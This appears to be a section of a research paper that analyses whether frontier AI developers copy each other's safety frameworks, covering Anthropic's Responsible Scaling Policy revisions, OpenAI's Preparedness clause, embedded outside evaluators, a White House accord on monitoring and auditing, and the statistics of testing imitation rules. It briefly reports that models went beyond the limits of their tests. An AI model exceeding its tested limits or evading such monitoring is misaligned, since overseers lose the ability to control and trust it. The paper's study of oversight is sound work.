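In a frontier safety framework, an AI company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and which safeguards the company would then need. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own in May 2024.

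This looks like imitation, with one innovator and two rivals copying it in turn. Anthropic sees it that way too, according to a summary of its announcements in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). But OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not yet have the evidence to copy the policy on the basis of its results. They published their frameworks before Anthropic first activated the policy's stricter safeguards in May 2025, so nobody knew how much such a policy would burden a developer once a model became dangerous enough to trigger them.

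The next wave of frameworks followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs that February, and the promise explains the timing better than copying does. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on the frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can no longer legally go without one in California.

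The strategy itself has also changed. As GovAI explains, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. The chain therefore leaves out part of what happened, because it fixes the meaning of "safe" throughout a run, while Anthropic has made quite different promises under the same policy name.

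The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also gives some idea of how often a company revises its policy. It lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, or one every 128 days on average, so quarterly reviews were a reasonable guess for the earlier waiting times. Four came in the first 29 months and four in the next four and a half, though eight revisions are too few to rule out a constant rate. Most changed details, such as the definition of a threshold. Only the February 2026 version, "a comprehensive rewrite", changed how Anthropic would respond to its rivals. A modeller who treats every revision as a possible change of strategy would therefore have one switch in almost three years.

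### Written rules for responding to rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written down part of a revision protocol. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's commitments are in an appendix added in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The table summarizes the current wording. In it, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

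| Company | What would trigger a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements |
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | All competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their safeguards, and delays if necessary |
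| Anthropic | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but may not delay |

OpenAI attaches four conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One worry is that it gives the least careful developer some influence over OpenAI's standards.

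None of these triggers depends on what a rival earns. The last row comes closest to imitation because the idea comes from a competitor, but Anthropic would judge the idea by how much it reduces risk and how much it would burden Anthropic. Sandholm analyses mixed rules of this kind.

The number of rivals matters differently here than under Fermi imitation. One careless developer is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, while Anthropic's third row requires good behaviour from every relevant competitor. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the probability that all four have them is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the probability that at least one lacks them is 59%. This is only an illustration, because the two companies use different standards, but it suggests that extra rivals make loosening easier to justify and matching harder to trigger.

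Anthropic's condition about all competitors resembles best response when five developers enter a single race with a setback risk of 0.9. In that race, Safe is the better choice only if the other four are already Safe. If every company followed only that rule, none would switch to Safe first. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem because it also lists measures the company plans to take whatever others do. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, a difficulty that players in the chain never face.

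Anthropic justifies the 2026 rewrite with a prediction about what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds, "Although this situation has not yet arisen, it looks likely enough". All five protocols respond to current payoffs, so none could produce a switch for this reason. A sceptic could reply that a company that found its old promise too burdensome would offer the same explanation, and the document doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which is true.

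Policies also don't record everything a company does. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. That version allows for such a step, since Anthropic states in it that it would strongly consider pausing outside the listed scenarios. But tracking strategies through policy versions alone would miss one of the largest changes of the year. An imitation model would also misdescribe the pause, because the first company to pause in such a model can do so only through random mutation, whereas Anthropic made a deliberate decision that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended in an essay.

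### Outside evaluators

The best candidate for a recorded case of copying is OpenAI's pledge on access for outside evaluators. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators who work inside the company the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's pledge as a response to Amodei's.

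Anthropic also moved first in practice. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

When Altman made his pledge, Anthropic's evaluators had not yet started, so he had no results to compare. Later results were only partly visible. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is a large part of what a rival would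 want to know about the payoff to moving fast. Anthropic's rivals therefore had less information than Fermi imitators, who see exactly what the other player earns.

Companies may still learn about payoffs in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one he has used for years. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. Amodei has a stake in this account and gives no figures or named cases. If he is right, though, the other company observes its own loss and learns that it would recruit better with the practice. That is closer to weighing its own options than to comparing its profits with Anthropic's. He also thinks the effect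 is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, which would mean the players are not interchangeable.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI switched strategy at all. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI had already named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers and reported giving assessors early versions of its o3 model. METR had also already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and one of METR's staff had spent three weeks trying to break part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security.

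The new arrangements go further, but their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners.

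Whether and when OpenAI adopted the strategy depends on how the strategy is defined. OpenAI was already using outside evaluators in 2025. It adopted the practice of having them work on site in November 2026, and it has promised to give them an employee's access but has not yet done so.

Two other events could explain the timing. During the summer, several companies disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of their tests. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified such incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught such incidents, because these arose much earlier in development. Any company convinced by this argument had a reason to bring evaluators in, whatever its rivals did.

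The other event was an agreement at the White House, which came between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling that agreement and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's October announcement cites both its own pledge and the agreement.

### Six signatures on one day

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

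The chain can't represent six companies changing course together, because only one player revises at a time. If each company picked a random day in a 90-day quarter to announce a new policy, all six would pick the same day about once in six billion quarters. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may keep revising together.

Developers who revise their strategies together can make changes that none of them would gain from making alone. In the earlier race between pairs of developers, all-Unsafe is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong Nash equilibrium, because developers who left it together would each earn 50 instead of 7.5.

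Whether an agreement lasts still depends on how the companies revise their strategies afterwards. In the single race with five entrants, a best responder, which weighs its own options, would keep to an all-Safe agreement because breaking it would cut its earnings from 20 to 15. But if one company did slip, it would earn more than the other four and imitators would copy it, so the agreement is fragile among imitators.

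The accord creates no legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms similarly. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. According to the accord's text, the measures might eventually become law. A company could therefore sign because it expects this to make stricter rules less likely, or because it wants a say in the standards before they become compulsory. Both reasons depend on expected future payoffs, which outsiders can't observe.

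The signatories aren't interchangeable either. Nvidia mainly sells chips to companies that build advanced models, so its stake in a race between developers is quite different from OpenAI's. The options were more fixed than in the other cases because everyone signed the same two-page document. But "an independent auditor" could still mean anything from someone who visits once a year to a permanent team with the same access as an employee.

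### Why firms copy one another

Copying the most profitable rival is only one of the kinds of imitation that management researchers have found between companies. Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, distinguish copying common practices, copying companies with traits such as large size, and copying practices that seem to have worked well for others. They found all three in how companies choose an investment bank to advise on an acquisition, but companies copied on the basis of results only when the results were highly conspicuous.

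Fermi and proportional imitation belong to the third kind. The results of a successful safety policy rarely stand out, because success means that nothing happens. Copying what is common, or what a leading company does, doesn't require knowing those results. Haunschild and Miner also found that uncertainty makes companies more likely to copy whatever is common, and there is considerable uncertainty about AI risk. A modeller could represent such copying by making the chance of switching to a strategy depend on how many rivals use it, or which ones, instead of on payoffs.

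*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of imitation by motive. Some firms follow others because they think the others know something they don't. Other firms match a rival to avoid falling behind it or to soften competition between them. Altman's pledge fits either motive. OpenAI may have taken Anthropic's decision as evidence that embedded evaluators were useful, or it may have wanted to deny Anthropic an advantage with recruits and politicians. In the second case, OpenAI would have had a reason to match Anthropic's announcement more closely than the access Anthropic gave evaluators.

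Companies can also end up with similar policies without copying each other, and the record contains examples of most of the usual reasons:

- **Shared information.** The incidents of summer 2026 gave several companies the same warning. They also have advisers in common. METR promoted safety frameworks from 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, and later compiled the elements that companies' policies share. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on models and information from several participants.
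- **Regulation.** California's law and the Seoul deadline both pushed companies towards the same kind of document at the same time.
- **Staff movement.** Amodei and other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. People who have worked together may write similar policies because they hold similar views, whichever company publishes first.
- **Public pressure.** After a widely reported incident, every company faces the same questions from journalists and legislators, and a pledge is a cheap answer.

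Each explanation implies a different pattern. Companies that respond to a deadline should act just before it, regardless of who went first. If employees carry ideas between companies, a company should change its policy soon after hiring from a rival. If companies respond to shared warnings, those that receive them should act even if no rival has. If companies imitate success, they should wait until a practice has visibly succeeded, and none of the cases above shows that. In the autumn of 2026, a rival's pledge, recent incidents, a presidential accord and heavy press coverage all came within a few weeks, so OpenAI's move is equally consistent with most of these explanations.

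### How many decisions a test would need

Suppose that one revision rule predicts that a company will switch with probability 0.7 and another predicts 0.5, and that the first is true. Each switch then favours the first rule by a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure to switch multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On a logarithmic scale, the average gain per observation is

0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) = 0.082

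Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln(20), or about 3.00. At an average of 0.082 per observation, that takes about 36 independent observations. Because results vary by chance, that many observations give a little under a 50% chance of reaching 20 to 1. An 80% chance takes about 70.

The record contains far fewer cases than that. One company acted separately after a rival had moved in three cases: OpenAI's framework in 2023, Google DeepMind's framework in 2024 and OpenAI's evaluator pilot in 2026. Three switches would give odds of 1.4³, or 2.7 to 1. If OpenAI's pilot doesn't count as a switch, because it gave less access than Anthropic did, the odds drop to 1.2 to 1. The Seoul promise and the White House accord have many signatures, but they are only two events, and in neither did companies revise their strategies separately.

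Even 2.7 to 1 overstates the evidence, because cases like these get noticed only when somebody switches. A company that considers a rival's new policy and decides against it seldom announces that decision. If the data include only switches, both rules predict every entry with certainty, and the ratio is exactly 1 to 1 however many cases there are.

A researcher could try to fix this by checking every company every quarter and recording those that did nothing. Six companies over six quarters would give 36 observations, but they wouldn't be independent, since the same news reaches all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between companies in the same quarter, the standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of observations by 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, leaving the equivalent of about ten independent ones. Getting the equivalent of 36 would take just over five years of quarterly checks,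 during which the rules, the companies and the options would have to stay the same.

Real companies also change strategy much less than half the time. If the two rules predict a switch in 7% and 5% of quarters, the number of observations required rises from 36 to about 800. Six companies would need 33 years to produce that many, even if they decided independently.

Researchers could learn more from fewer cases by looking where the rules disagree sharply. In the earlier example with two Safe and four Unsafe developers, Fermi imitation and the Smith rule give an Unsafe developer almost the same chance of turning Safe, so no realistic number of such decisions would show which rule fits better. The rules differ more for a Safe developer that earns slightly less than its Unsafe rivals but would lose by joining them. Fermi imitation gives it a 0.41 chance of switching, and the Smith rule gives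 it no chance. A single switch would refute the Smith rule, and six reviews without one would favour it over Fermi imitation by more than 20 to 1. The most useful companies to watch are therefore careful ones whose less careful rivals are doing a little better. Researchers could recognise such a case only if they knew what each company earns from its safety policy and what it would earn from another, which the companies may not know.
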